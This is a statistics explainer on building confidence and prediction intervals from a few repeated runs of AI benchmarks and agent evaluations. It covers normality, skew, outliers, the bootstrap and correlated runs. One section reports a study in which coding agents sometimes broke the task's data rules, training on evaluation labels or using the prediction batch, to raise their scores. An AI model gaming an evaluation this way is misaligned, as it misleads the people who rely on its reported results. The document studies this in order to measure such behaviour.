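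A prediction interval for one run relies more heavily on normality than a confidence interval from the same data. A hundred past runs are enough to estimate μ precisely and make the confidence interval reliable, but they don't make the distribution of the next score any closer to normal. Averaging reduces the prediction interval's reliance on normality only if the interval is for the mean of many future runs, as well as being based on many past ones.

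### Using the range of the runs

We can predict a range for the next score without assuming a shape for the distribution of scores. The method assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are runs that share a disturbance, such as a faulty web page that lowers past and future scores alike. The method also assumes that the scores are continuous, so that no two are equal.

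Now add the next score to the n existing ones and rank all n + 1. The next score is equally likely to have any rank. It is the highest with probability 1/(n + 1) and the lowest with the same probability, and otherwise it lies between the lowest and highest of the existing runs. The range of n runs therefore contains the next one with probability

1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

With five runs, the chance that the next score falls within their range is 4/6, or 67%. The five example scores range from 69.8 to 72.0, so that range is a 67% prediction interval for the sixth. The t formula at 67% gives 69.7 to 71.9, almost the same width, so assuming normality gains little at this level. But the t formula can also give a 95% interval from five runs, while the range needs 39 runs to reach 95%. The range reaches 82% with ten runs and 94% with 30.

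Benchmark scores aren't continuous, since two runs can get the same number of questions right. Ties can't lower the probability that the next score falls within the range of the earlier ones, provided that a score equal to the lowest or highest counts as inside. For the kernel-exploit agent, whose five runs each solved between 8 and 13 tasks, the probability that a sixth run falls in that range is at least 67%.

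The same ranking argument gives the probability that all of the next m runs stay within the range of the first n. This happens only if the highest and lowest of the n + m scores are both among the first n, which has probability n(n − 1)/((n + m)(n + m − 1)). For five past and five future runs, that is 20/90, or 22%. An evaluator should therefore expect a second batch of five to produce a new high or a new low even if the system has not changed.

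Tian and colleagues also describe conformal prediction, which applies the ranking idea to distances instead of scores. An evaluator picks a candidate for the next score, measures how far each of the six scores, including the candidate, lies from the mean of the other five, and rejects the candidate if its distance is the largest. The true next score has the largest distance with probability 1/6, so the accepted values form an 83% prediction interval. In the example, the interval runs from 69.0 to 72.3.

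With five runs, this method gives higher coverage than the plain range because it rejects one rank out of six instead of two. It can reach 95% coverage with 19 runs instead of 39. With five, a 95% conformal interval would have to include every possible score, so an evaluator who wants a useful 95% prediction has to assume something about the shape of the score distribution.

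## Why are the scores of repeated runs often close to normal, and when are they not?

It is hard to tell the shape of a distribution from five scores. But we have reason to expect benchmark scores to be close to normal, because each run's score is an average over many separate answers, and a sum of many independent random terms tends towards a normal distribution.

### The standard deviation of a run score

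Suppose the answers within a run are independent of one another. The mark on question i is 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p_i(1 − p_i). That comes to 0.25 for a coin flip, 0.09 for a question the model gets right nine times in ten, and zero for a settled question, one that it always gets right or always gets wrong. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the number of right answers in a run has variance

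D = Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

Dividing the number of right answers by q gives the run score, whose standard deviation is therefore

σ = √D / q = √(Σ p_i(1 − p_i)) / q

In the earlier benchmark of four questions, with p_i equal to 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, D is 0.25 and σ is 0.5/4 = 0.125. This matches the two possible scores, 0.5 and 0.75, which lie 0.125 on either side of the mean.

Settled questions add nothing to D. If an evaluator adds 400 of them to a benchmark of 100 questions, σ falls to a fifth of its previous value, but the distribution keeps the same shape.

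Statisticians call the distribution of the number of right answers Poisson binomial. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson Binomial Distribution*, give its variance in a second form, which in the notation used here is

D = qμ(1 − μ) − Σ (p_i − μ)²

The first term is the binomial variance, which D equals if every question has the same probability μ. Any differences between the questions' probabilities make D smaller. For example, a model that averages 50% on 100 questions has a σ of 5 points if it has a 50% chance of getting each question right, and a σ of zero if it always gets the same 50 right.

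### A central limit theorem over questions

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal if no small group of them dominates. The terms in a run's score are the marks on the questions, so the scores can be nearly normal even when there are only three runs. Adding runs does not bring the distribution of scores closer to normal. It only improves x̄ and s as estimates of μ and σ, and the t-distribution already allows for the error in those estimates when runs are few.

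The marks summed in a run don't have to be identically distributed for its score to be close to normal. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, tested reasoning strategies and models with 30 runs per configuration, on six test sets of 50 to 109 questions. To plan the number of runs, they assumed that scores were roughly normal because they are scaled sums of "independent and identically distributed Bernoulli variables", meaning independent yes-or-no results with the same probability of a yes. But questions differ in difficulty, so the marks within a run are not identically distributed. The t interval requires the run scores to be identically distributed, and they are, because each question has the same p_i in every run.

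The error does little harm in *ReasonBENCH* because the central limit theorem still applies, and Potatmitis and colleagues used the assumption only for planning and computed their intervals with a bootstrap. But someone who took the wording literally would use the binomial variance, which is usually too large.

How close to normal is a given run score? Bounds of the Berry–Esseen type, named after two mathematicians who found the first ones in the early 1940s, limit the error. Let R be the number of right answers, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal draw is at most z. Tang and Tang report that for every whole number k from 0 to q,

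|P(R ≤ k) − Φ((k − qμ)/√D)| ≤ 0.7915/√D

So the normal curve's probability of at most k right answers is wrong by no more than 0.7915 divided by the standard deviation of R. This limit doesn't include the number of questions, so it is the same for a benchmark of 10,000 questions with D = 4 as for sixteen fair coin flips.

The guarantee is weak because it has to hold in the worst case. It ensures an error below 0.05 only when D is above about 250, which takes a thousand coin flips. For 25 coin flips, the bound is 0.32, but the largest actual error is 0.08. Almost all of that error arises because the normal curve is smooth while the score changes in whole questions. Evaluating the curve at k + ½ instead of k reduces the largest error to about 0.001.

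The balance of the undecided questions matters as well as their number. A question with p_i = 0.9 can pull a score down by much more than it can push it up, so a benchmark full of such questions has a longer tail of low scores. The usual measure of this lopsidedness is the skewness:

skewness = Σ p_i(1 − p_i)(1 − 2p_i) / D^(3/2)

With 36 coin flips, D is 9 and the skewness is zero. With 100 questions at p_i = 0.9, D is also 9, but the skewness is −0.27. If half of those 100 questions have p_i = 0.1 instead, the contributions of the two halves cancel and the skewness is zero.

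### Twelve configurations, ten runs each

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* has enough repeated runs to compare this theory with a real benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. In each of its 500 tasks, an agent must fix a reported problem in a software project, and automated tests check the fix. The researchers combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and runs the agent loop. They ran each pair ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend and ten times at temperature 0, for 60,000 attempts in all.

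The table gives the mean and s in percentage points, with the p-value of a normality test explained below.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature: mean, s | p-value | Temperature 0: mean, s | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4, 0.7 | 0.149 | 16.4, 1.2 | 0.809 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9, 1.4 | 0.834 | 22.3, 1.8 | 0.830 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4, 1.0 | 0.016 | 20.4, 1.0 | 0.134 |
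| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4, 1.5 | 0.996 | 19.2, 1.5 | 0.383 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5, 1.1 | 0.190 | 63.8, 1.6 | 0.893 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9, 1.5 | 0.733 | 35.4, 1.7 | 0.695 |

The standard deviations range from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the gap between a configuration's best and worst runs ranges from 2.2 to 6.0 points. On 500 tasks, standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.8 points are 3.5 and 9 tasks. Squaring these gives values of D of about 12 and 81, the same as the variance in the number of heads from 49 and 324 coin flips. With D this large, the scores should be fairly close to normal.

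Other figures in the paper provide a test of the formula for σ. The paper estimates how often at least one of five attempts at a task succeeds, and how often all five do. The difference between these rates is the probability that some of the five attempts succeed and others fail. For a single task this probability equals 5u(1 − u), where u = p_i(1 − p_i). Because u is at most ¼, the probability lies between 3.75u and 5u. For Devstral-2 on nano-agent the two rates were 76.2% and 49.1%, a difference of 27.1 points. The average u is therefore between 0.054 and 0.072, which gives a σ of 1.0 to 1.2 points. The s of the ten run scores was 1.1 points, which is within this range.

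For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, the same calculation gives 1.2 to 1.4 points, and the observed s is 1.5. That gap is small given that s from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter. The binomial formula gives 2.2 points for the first agent and 2.1 for the second.

#### What the normality tests show

The researchers also checked normality directly, because they assumed it when calculating how many runs it takes to detect an improvement. They used the Shapiro–Wilk test, which sorts the scores and compares them with the values expected from sorted normal draws. The result, W, is at most 1, and a low value suggests the data are not normal. The p-value is the probability that normal data would give a W at least as low. The p-value was above the usual threshold of 0.05 in 11 of the 12 configurations.

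The exception was DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent at temperature 1, with W = 0.80 and p = 0.016. This is explained by one low run, which scored 28.8%, while the ten runs averaged 31.4% and the best reached 32.4%. The low run solved 13 fewer tasks than average and contributes about three quarters of the sum of squared deviations used to compute s. Without it, s would fall from 1.0 to roughly 0.4 points. Qwen3-32B on nano-agent had a smaller variance and passed the test, although the paper describes the DeepSWE-preview configuration as the one with the smallest variance.

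The published figures don't show whether something went wrong in that run or it was bad luck. Bad luck is quite possible, because even if all twelve configurations had perfectly normal scores, there would be a 46% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 and an 18% chance of one as low as 0.016.

The eleven passes are weak evidence too. *Normality Tests for Statistical Analysis* warns that small samples usually pass because the tests have little power to detect a departure from normality. In simulations in *Naturalistic sleep tracking in a longitudinal cohort*, about two thirds of samples of seven values from a strongly skewed log-normal distribution still passed as normal. In *Testing for normality in regression models*, data confined between 0 and 1, as benchmark scores are, passed in 75% to 96% of simulations although they were not normal.

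*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* acknowledges that ten runs give the test limited power. The size of D is a better argument for treating these scores as normal, because it doesn't depend on a test that most non-normal samples would also pass.

### Three coin flips

Now take a benchmark of 100 questions on which the model always gets the same 70 right and the same 27 wrong, and has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other three right. D is 0.75 and σ is 0.87 points. The score can take only four values: 70 and 73, with probability 1/8 each, and 71 and 72, with probability 3/8 each. The long-run mean is 71.5.

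Three runs all get the same score with probability

2 × (1/8)³ + 2 × (3/8)³ = 56/512 = 10.9%

When all three runs get the same score, s is zero and the t interval shrinks to that single score. The interval then misses the mean, because the mean is 71.5 and none of the four possible scores equals it. In every other case the interval from three runs contains 71.5, so its coverage is 89.1%.

| Runs | Chance that all scores agree | Coverage of the 95% t interval |
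|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.3% | 68.8% |
| 3 | 10.9% | 89.1% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 93.8% |

With five runs, the interval misses exactly when all five scores fall on the same side of 71.5, which has a probability of 1/16. The resulting coverage of 93.8% is surprisingly good for a distribution with four possible values, largely because the distribution is symmetric. In this example, the interval has serious problems only with two or three runs.

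For larger D, if the scores are roughly normal apart from moving in whole questions, the probability that three runs all get the same score is about 0.092/D. This probability falls below 1% when D is just over 9, which takes 37 coin flips. For the coding agents above, the probability is between 0.1% and 0.8%.

### Small benchmarks

Some real benchmarks are close to the three-coin benchmark. *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) used 28 tasks to test whether language models can operate particle-physics software. It ran ten locally hosted models five times each, which gives 280 combinations of model and task. In 231 of these, the model passed every time or failed every time. The result varied between runs in the other 49, an average of about five tasks per model.

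The ten models' standard deviations in the number of tasks passed averaged 0.94. The mean of their squares gives a D of 0.95, barely more than for the three coins. At that level, about one in ten sets of three runs would have three identical scores.

Qwen2.5-Coder 14B passed 10 tasks in four of its five runs and 11 in the other, which gives a t interval for the mean of 9.6 to 10.8 tasks. It passed 9 in the separate single run that Singh and Vempati used for their leaderboard. That result is below the t interval but within the prediction interval for one further run, 8.8 to 11.6. Singh and Vempati advise against ranking models that are only one or two passes apart, and these results support that advice.

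Another benchmark of nearly the same size has far more variance. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tests coding assistants on 16 scenarios, each with a neutral simulated user and an ill-tempered one, for 32 cases in all. In five runs, the model GLM-5.1 passed the automated checks every time in 15 cases and failed every time in one. Of the other 16 cases, it passed 3 once, 5 twice, 4 three times and 4 four times. These unstable cases make up half the benchmark, although Podivilov and colleagues call them a small set.

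If those pass rates are the true probabilities, D is 3.3 and σ is 5.7 points. The true D is probably somewhat higher, because a pass rate from five results tends to be closer to 0 or 1 than the true probability. This benchmark has only four more cases than the physics benchmark but at least three times the D, so its scores should be closer to normal even though they vary more.

For a contest of 30 questions, such as AIME'24, D is at most 7.5, which it reaches if the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. The largest possible σ is therefore 9.1 points. Yuan and colleagues found a standard deviation of 9.15 points on that contest across twelve hardware and batch settings, just above this maximum. Chance probably inflated their figure, since a standard deviation from twelve scores is easily off by a fifth. In a more ordinary case, the model has a 50% chance on ten questions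 and always gets the same result on each of the other 20. σ is then 5.3 points, and three runs have the same score 3.6% of the time.

The same 4-point standard deviation, which Potatmitis and colleagues used in their planning, corresponds to a D of 16 on their 100-question sets but only 4 on their 50-question sets.

### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. D is then small for those models, because it can't exceed the binomial variance, qμ(1 − μ). For example, a model that averages 98% on 100 questions has a D of at most 1.96. Evaluators can estimate qμ(1 − μ) from a single run. If it is small, the scores can't be close to normal, but if it is large, they may be, depending on how many questions are settled.

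High scores also lack the symmetry that helped in the three-coin example. Suppose a model always gets 97 of 100 questions right and has a 95% chance of getting each of the other three right. Its long-run mean is 99.85. In 46% of five-run experiments, every run scores 100, so the t interval is 100 ± 0. The interval therefore misses the mean nearly half the time, and it is always too high when it misses.

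Improving a system can make its results on individual questions more consistent across runs without bringing its score close to the maximum. One *ReasonBENCH* experiment tested search-based strategies on combining four numbers to make 24. Replacing the model's own scoring of intermediate steps with an exact check raised the average score and made the runs vary less. The check probably moved many of the p_i towards 1 by reducing bad guesses along the way.

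### Temperature 0

When answers are short, greedy decoding often gives nearly every question the same verdict in every run. In Suzuki's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed four verdicts. If those four were coin flips, D would be only 1, so it is doubtful that the scores are close to normal.

For agents, by contrast, the spread of run scores clearly did not collapse at temperature 0. In the SWE-bench experiment, s was higher at temperature 0 than at the recommended temperature in four of the six pairs, and never lower. With ten runs each, none of those four increases is large enough by itself to rule out chance. Potatmitis and colleagues likewise found that the middle half of the run scores was about as wide at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases wider. They suggest server batching and random choices within the strategies as possible causes.

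With greedy decoding, two runs of DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent still diverged, but typically at the 56th token instead of the 5th. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same task produced the same 93 tokens before one turned to searching for a particular piece of code and the other to checking the source code more generally. The first put its fix in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded.

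Many tasks can therefore stay undecided, meaning that the model may solve or fail them on any given attempt. At temperature 0, Devstral-2 solved 35.4% of R2E-Gym tasks per attempt, but 60.3% at least once in five attempts. For any single task, the probability of at least one success in five attempts exceeds the probability of success in one attempt by at most 0.535. The average difference was 24.9 percentage points, so by these estimates at least 46% of the 500 tasks were undecided.

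If a system is deterministic, such as an open-weight model on a private server with routines whose results don't depend on how requests are batched, every p_i is 0 or 1 and every run gives the same score. An interval of zero width is then correct, because the long-run mean equals that score. Three matching scores don't prove that a system is deterministic, because scores that vary between runs can also match by chance. But if two runs with the same score got different questions right, the system isn't deterministic and the zero-width interval is wrong.

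## How far off is the interval when scores are skewed or have outliers?

How far off a t interval is depends on how the scores depart from normality. If extreme scores are equally likely in both directions, 95% intervals tend to be wider than they need to be. If the scores have a long tail on one side, intervals miss too often, and mostly in the same direction. Intervals do worst when there is a rare kind of run that the evaluator hasn't yet seen. Textbooks long taught that moderate departures from normality hardly affect t. *A Comment on WMS, page 525* (2010), a teaching note from the College of the Holy Cross, describes this as the consensus through the 1970s and now somewhat dated.

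### One odd run

Suppose n − 1 runs all score a, and one scores a + d. The mean is then a + d/n, and the squared distances from it add up to d²(n − 1)/n. Dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root gives

s = |d|/√n, so s/√n = |d|/n

The odd run moves the mean by |d|/n, and the standard error is also exactly |d|/n. However extreme the odd run is, the usual score a stays one standard error from the mean, well inside the 95% interval. With four runs at 70 and one at 50, the interval is 66 ± 11.1. If the odd run scores 30 instead, the interval is 62 ± 22.2. An outlier in the sample can therefore make the interval much wider, but the interval still contains the other scores.

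Student remarked in 1908 that a mean far from its target tends to come with a large standard deviation, so the two errors partly cancel in the t ratio (quoted in Hendriks, IJzerman-Boon and Klaassen, 2006, *Student's t-Statistic under Unimodal Densities*).

### Symmetric scores with heavy or light tails

Hotelling (1961), in *The Behavior of Some Standard Statistical Tests under Nonstandard Conditions*, calculated the size of this effect for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the normal curve. The nominal 95% interval covers the centre 96.1% of the time with two observations, 96.7% with three and 96.9% with four. For the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, the interval from two observations covers the centre 97.8% of the time.

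Hendriks and colleagues simulated 100 million samples for each of several distribution shapes and sample sizes. The table gives the multipliers that would have produced exactly 95% coverage.

| Shape of the scores | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (all values in a range equally likely) | 5.74 | 3.15 | 2.27 |
| Triangular | 4.40 | 2.83 | 2.25 |
| Normal | 4.30 | 2.78 | 2.23 |
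| Laplace | 3.48 | 2.49 | 2.15 |
| Cauchy | 2.94 | 2.15 | 1.86 |

Undercoverage comes from light tails. Uniform scores have no extreme values to inflate s when the sample mean is off. With two observations, the t interval covers the centre of a uniform distribution 92.7% of the time, according to an exact formula from Hendriks and colleagues. With five, interpolating in their results gives between 93% and 94%. Basu and DasGupta (1995), in *Robustness of Standard Confidence Intervals for Location Parameters Under Departure from Normality*, found that at high confidence levels no symmetric single-peaked distribution has lower coverage than the uniform.

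A cautious evaluator who believes the score distribution is symmetric and single-peaked can therefore use the uniform row, as Hendriks and colleagues recommend. In the worked example, with a mean of 70.8 and a standard error of 0.4, this widens the interval from ±1.11 to ±1.26.

Benjamini (1983), in *Is the t test really conservative when the parent distribution is long-tailed?*, proved the reassuring result about heavy tails only for large enough critical values. Hendriks and colleagues put his threshold at n − 1, which the 95% critical values reach for two, three and four runs but not for five. Bakirov and Székely (2006), in *Student's t-Test for Gaussian Scale Mixtures*, showed that Student's two-sided critical values remain valid for larger samples too, at 95% confidence and above, for a broad family of distributions. In this family, each score comes from a normal distribution with the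 same centre but a randomly varying standard deviation. An agent whose scores scatter more when the server is busy might produce scores like this.

At low confidence levels the result reverses. Basu and DasGupta proved that if the multiplier is below 1, coverage can fall to zero for some symmetric single-peaked distributions. This happens because when one score dwarfs all the others, the centre of the distribution lies almost exactly one standard error from the sample mean, which is outside the interval. Many charts show error bars of one standard error, which are right at this threshold and correspond to 62.6% confidence with five runs.

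### A long tail on one side

Many things can go wrong in a run and lower its score, but few can raise it by as much, so a long tail of low scores is more plausible than two equal tails. If none of a few runs falls in the tail, their mean is too high and their standard deviation is too small. Both errors tend to put the interval above μ. If the runs include a very low score, the mean drops, but the interval also becomes much wider and probably still contains μ. Reineke, Baggett and Elfessi describe the general rule that the t-statistic is skewed in the opposite direction from the scores, which raises the error rate on one side and lowers it on the other.

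Suppose each run falls short of some ceiling by an amount that follows the exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, with small shortfalls common and large ones rare. Let S be the total shortfall of two runs, measured in units of the mean shortfall. For a given S, the gap between the two runs is equally likely to take any value from 0 to S, and the t interval misses the long-run mean score when that gap is less than |S − 2|/12.706. Averaging over S gives a coverage of 91.1%. The interval lies entirely above the long-run mean score in 7.8% of experiments and entirely below it in 1.1%. The same method for three runs gives a coverage of about 88%, with 10.9% of intervals too high and 0.7% too low.

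The exponential distribution has a skewness of 2, whereas the previous section's benchmark of 100 questions, each with a 90% chance of a right answer, had a skewness of −0.27. Mild skewness has little effect on coverage. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, simulated 1,000 samples of ten from a skewed triangular distribution and computed intervals with 1.96 as the multiplier. Coverage was 91%. With normal scores, this multiplier gives 92% instead of the intended 95%, so the choice of multiplier lowered coverage more than the skewness did.

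### A rare kind of run

Suppose an agent's scores are normal with mean 70 and standard deviation 1, except that in one run out of ten a tool fails and the score drops by 20 points. The long-run mean is 68. Five runs include no failure with probability

0.9⁵ = 59%

In that case the interval is typically about 70 ± 1.2, and it contains 68 only 9% of the time. If exactly one run fails, the interval is about 66 ± 11 and easily contains 68. The narrow interval looks like the result of a better experiment, even though it is usually wrong. Overall coverage is 46%.

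With three runs, there is a 73% chance that none of them shows the failure. With ten runs the chance is 35%, and it takes 29 runs to bring it below 5%.

How much rare runs reduce coverage depends on how far they move the mean. A failure that has probability p and lowers the score by d points lowers μ by pd. If pd is small next to the interval's usual half-width, t*σ/√n, missing the failure hardly affects coverage. Here pd is 2 points, which is larger than the usual half-width of 1.2. If the failure lowered the score by 2 points instead of 20, pd would be 0.2 and coverage would stay close to 95%.

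When ordinary runs barely vary, even a tiny pd can make the interval miss the mean far too often. Romano and Wolf simulated samples of ten in which each value was 1 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. Their 95% intervals, from the normal approximation and from three kinds of bootstrap, all contained the mean about 35% of the time. The true coverage can't exceed 40%, because 60% of such samples contain only zeros, so s is zero and the interval has no width whatever the multiplier.

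In principle, adding runs doesn't remove the problem. Lecture notes from the University of Chicago show that for any number of runs n, one of two possible scores can be made rare enough that all n scores agree with any desired probability below 1, while the mean lies elsewhere. With 100 runs, a second value that occurs once in 2,000 runs is absent 95% of the time. Two-valued cases are relevant to other distributions too. *Student's t-Test Without Symmetry Conditions* (Pinelis, 2006) shows that any distribution with mean zero is a mixture of mean-zero distributions with at most two values.

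### An agent that sometimes broke the rules

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, give a real example with enough runs to include rare ones. They gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked the agents to improve it. They scored each delivered program by its AUC on a million flights that the agents never saw. AUC is the probability that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. They tested three agents with two models each, and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under fixed settings. The starting program scored 0.7148.

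Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules. Five trained on labelled data meant only for evaluation, and scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. The other five computed features from the batch of flights they were predicting, and scored between 0.7116 and 0.8036. These ten runs included the seven highest scores. Removing them lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 and the median pairing's standard deviation from 0.0133 to 0.0107. The gap between the highest and lowest pairing means fell only from 0.0098 to 0.0095.

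Five of the violations came from one pairing, the agent Hermes with the model GLM-5.3 Flash. They made up nearly one in ten of its runs, so a sample of five runs from the pairing would include none of them 60% of the time. Missing them matters less than in the tool-failure example, because they raise the pairing's mean by only 0.0048, from 0.7379 to 0.7427, while a t interval from five compliant runs has a half-width of about 0.014. If compliant scores are roughly normal, such an interval still contains 0.7427 about 88% of the time. Compliant scores do look fairly symmetric, since their mean and median differ by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation in all six pairings.

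#### Which runs should count?

Whether to exclude the rule-breaking runs depends on which quantity you want to estimate, and the t interval doesn't help with that choice. The table compares the three agents on GLM-5.3 Flash. The last row is calculated from the published means.

| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | Target | pi | Hermes | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their scores | Mean score of whatever the agent delivers | 0.7361 | 0.7427 | 0.7417 |
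| Leave them out | Mean score of a compliant run | 0.7361 | 0.7379 | 0.7400 |
| Replace their scores with 0.7148 | Mean score for a user who rejects violations and keeps the starting program | 0.7361 | 0.7357 | 0.7395 |

Hermes comes first, second or third depending on the treatment. The differences are too small to establish a ranking even with 52 runs, but they show that the treatments measure different things. An evaluator who leaves runs out should also report how often that happened, because the mean of compliant runs doesn't describe what a user gets from one attempt. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report that 96.8% of attempts were compliant.

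Removing only one kind of violating run estimates a different quantity from removing them all. Removing only the runs that trained on evaluation labels gives a median standard deviation of 0.0111, and removing only those with batch features gives 0.0117. Neither figure predicts what would happen if the evaluator made the violation impossible, for example by hiding the labels behind a scoring interface, because the agent would then do something else in those runs and nobody knows how well it would score.

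Analysts should exclude a run because of what happened in it, never because of its score. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka traced how every delivered program used the data, and read each suspicious case. A simpler screen, which flagged programs that did much better on the evaluation data than on the unseen flights, would have removed two compliant runs and missed two that trained on the labels. A search for suspiciously high scores would have missed one rule-breaking run that scored below the starting program. The high scores were not measurement errors, since rule-breaking runs still took seven of the top ten places when the researchers retrained the programs and tested them on flights from the following year. Discarding such scores just because they are outliers makes s too small and leaves the target undefined.

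#### One task or hundreds

These scores came from a single task, so an unusual approach by the agent changed the whole run score. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, such as the one in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, one task can change the score by at most 0.2 points. If an agent had an independent 10% chance of breaking the rules on each task, a run would contain about 50 violations, with a standard deviation of 6.7. Every run would include some, and the run scores would have no second mode. The violations would still bias the score, but anyone who read the outputs of five runs would find them.

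Averaging over tasks doesn't help with a fault that affects a whole run, such as an expired password for a tool that every task needs. Such a fault adds a second mode to the distribution of run scores, however many tasks the benchmark has.

### Intervals without assumptions about shape

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no formula can avoid this problem for the mean of a completely unknown distribution. Suppose we start with any distribution of scores and, with a tiny probability 1/j, replace the score with an enormous number. A sample of n contains no replaced score with probability (1 − 1/j)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as j grows, but the enormous number can put the mean anywhere. Any procedure that always gives a finite interval will therefore miss the mean almost every time for some distribution, so its guaranteed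 coverage is zero. Romano and Wolf note that this holds even if we consider only distributions with finite moments of every order.

Benchmark scores lie between 0 and 100%, which rules out enormous values, but Novak (2020) shows in *On the T-test* that the t approximation can fail even for bounded distributions. Other intervals are valid for bounded scores. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) reports small-sample simulations in which a t bound with a nominal confidence of 80% sometimes achieved only 60%.

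The best-known valid interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the two-sided version in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* becomes

P(|x̄ − μ| ≥ h) ≤ 2·exp(−2nh²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives h = √(ln 40/(2n)). For five runs, h is 0.607, so the interval is the mean plus or minus 61 points. A half-width of one point would take more than 18,000 runs. The inequality uses only the run totals and their limits, not how closely the scores agree.

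Researchers have found tighter bounds. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) presents one that is never worse than Hoeffding's or an older bound by Anderson. Romano and Wolf built an interval that is valid for every distribution between 0 and 1 and becomes as narrow as the normal interval in large samples. For ten scores drawn from a uniform distribution, a simulated approximation to this interval had an average width of 0.46, compared with 0.73 for Anderson's and 0.35 for the normal formula.

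With five runs, though, no method that guarantees 95% coverage for all scores between 0 and 100 can always give a narrow interval. Suppose all five runs score 70. If the true distribution gives 70 with probability 1 − p and 0 with probability p, this happens with probability (1 − p)⁵, which exceeds 5% for every p below 45%. The interval must therefore contain the means of all these distributions, which go down to 38.5. Replacing the 0 with 100 shows that it must also reach up to 83.5, so it must be at least 45 points wide.

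An evaluator who reports ±1 point from five runs assumes that runs with very different scores are absent or too rare to matter. The five scores alone can't support that assumption. Even 52 runs without a violation, like those of pi on GLM-5.3 Flash, only rule out a violation rate above 5.6% at 95% confidence.

### Resampling three to five scores

The bootstrap replaces the normal curve with the observed scores, but it can't account for outliers missing from those scores. If five runs include no tool failure, no resample will include one either.

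As with *BC-Bench*, the percentile bootstrap also makes the interval too narrow when the scores have no skew or outliers. With three different scores, a resample has a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of drawing the lowest score all three times. That is more than the 2.5% that a 95% percentile interval leaves out at each end, so the interval always runs from the lowest score to the highest. For a continuous symmetric distribution, all three scores fall on the same side of the centre a quarter of the time, so coverage is only 75%. With five scores, coverage is at most 94% by the same argument, since no resampled mean can lie outside the range of the data.

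According to *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014), the percentile interval has too small a standard error and in effect uses the normal multiplier instead of t. With five runs, these two problems make it 37% narrower than the t interval. Some software corrects the narrowness by widening the percentile interval, but this can't add a kind of run that is missing from the sample.

A variant called the studentized bootstrap computes a t-statistic for each resample and uses the distribution of these statistics in place of Student's. In Romano and Wolf's simulations with ten values, its nominal 95% intervals covered the mean 95% to 99% of the time for four smooth shapes. With three runs, both ends of the interval are infinite, because resamples that repeat one score three times are common enough and have a standard deviation of zero, which makes their t-statistics infinite. With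 five runs, the interval can become enormous if three of the scores are nearly equal, since 8% of resamples contain only those three.

The bootstrap is more useful when there are dozens of runs and the quantity of interest has no simple formula. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used it to estimate the benefit of making three attempts and keeping the best compliant one, as judged on the evaluation data. The median score rose by 0.0081, with a 95% interval from 0.0063 to 0.0098. They resampled 52 runs per pairing. With five, the bootstrap would still give an interval, but its coverage would depend on whether those five included the unusual runs.

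## What if the runs are not independent of each other?

Suppose an evaluator does all five runs on an afternoon when a busy server makes the agent time out more often than usual. All five scores are low, but they are close to one another, so s does not reflect the effect of the slowdown, and the t interval is narrow and centered too low. The slow server is a shared component, a random influence common to several runs.

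### How correlation stretches t

A simple model writes each run score as

x_j = μ + B + e_j

B is the shared component, which has the same value in all n runs, and e_j is the variation that belongs to run j alone. B and the e_j are all independent and average zero. Let σ² be the variance of a single score and ρ the fraction of it that comes from B. Then ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two runs. It is 0 if the runs share nothing and 1 if they always get the same score.

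Averaging n runs divides the variance of the e_j part by n but leaves B as it was, so

variance of x̄ = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

B shifts every score and their mean by the same amount, so it drops out of the differences x_j − x̄ that determine s:

average of s² = σ²(1 − ρ)

With independent runs these two quantities would be σ²/n and σ². Correlation therefore makes the mean more variable and s smaller, and both effects lower coverage. If B and the e_j are normal, (x̄ − μ)/(s/√n) follows Student's t-distribution stretched by the factor

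√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/(1 − ρ))

For five runs and ρ = 0.2, the factor is √(1.8/0.8) = 1.5. The interval then contains μ only when an ordinary t value lies within 2.776/1.5 = 1.85 of zero, which happens 86% of the time. For ρ = 0.5, the factor is √6 = 2.45 and coverage is 68%.

| Correlation ρ | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 91% | 85% | 67% |
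| 0.2 | 92% | 86% | 74% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 68% | 49% | 28% |

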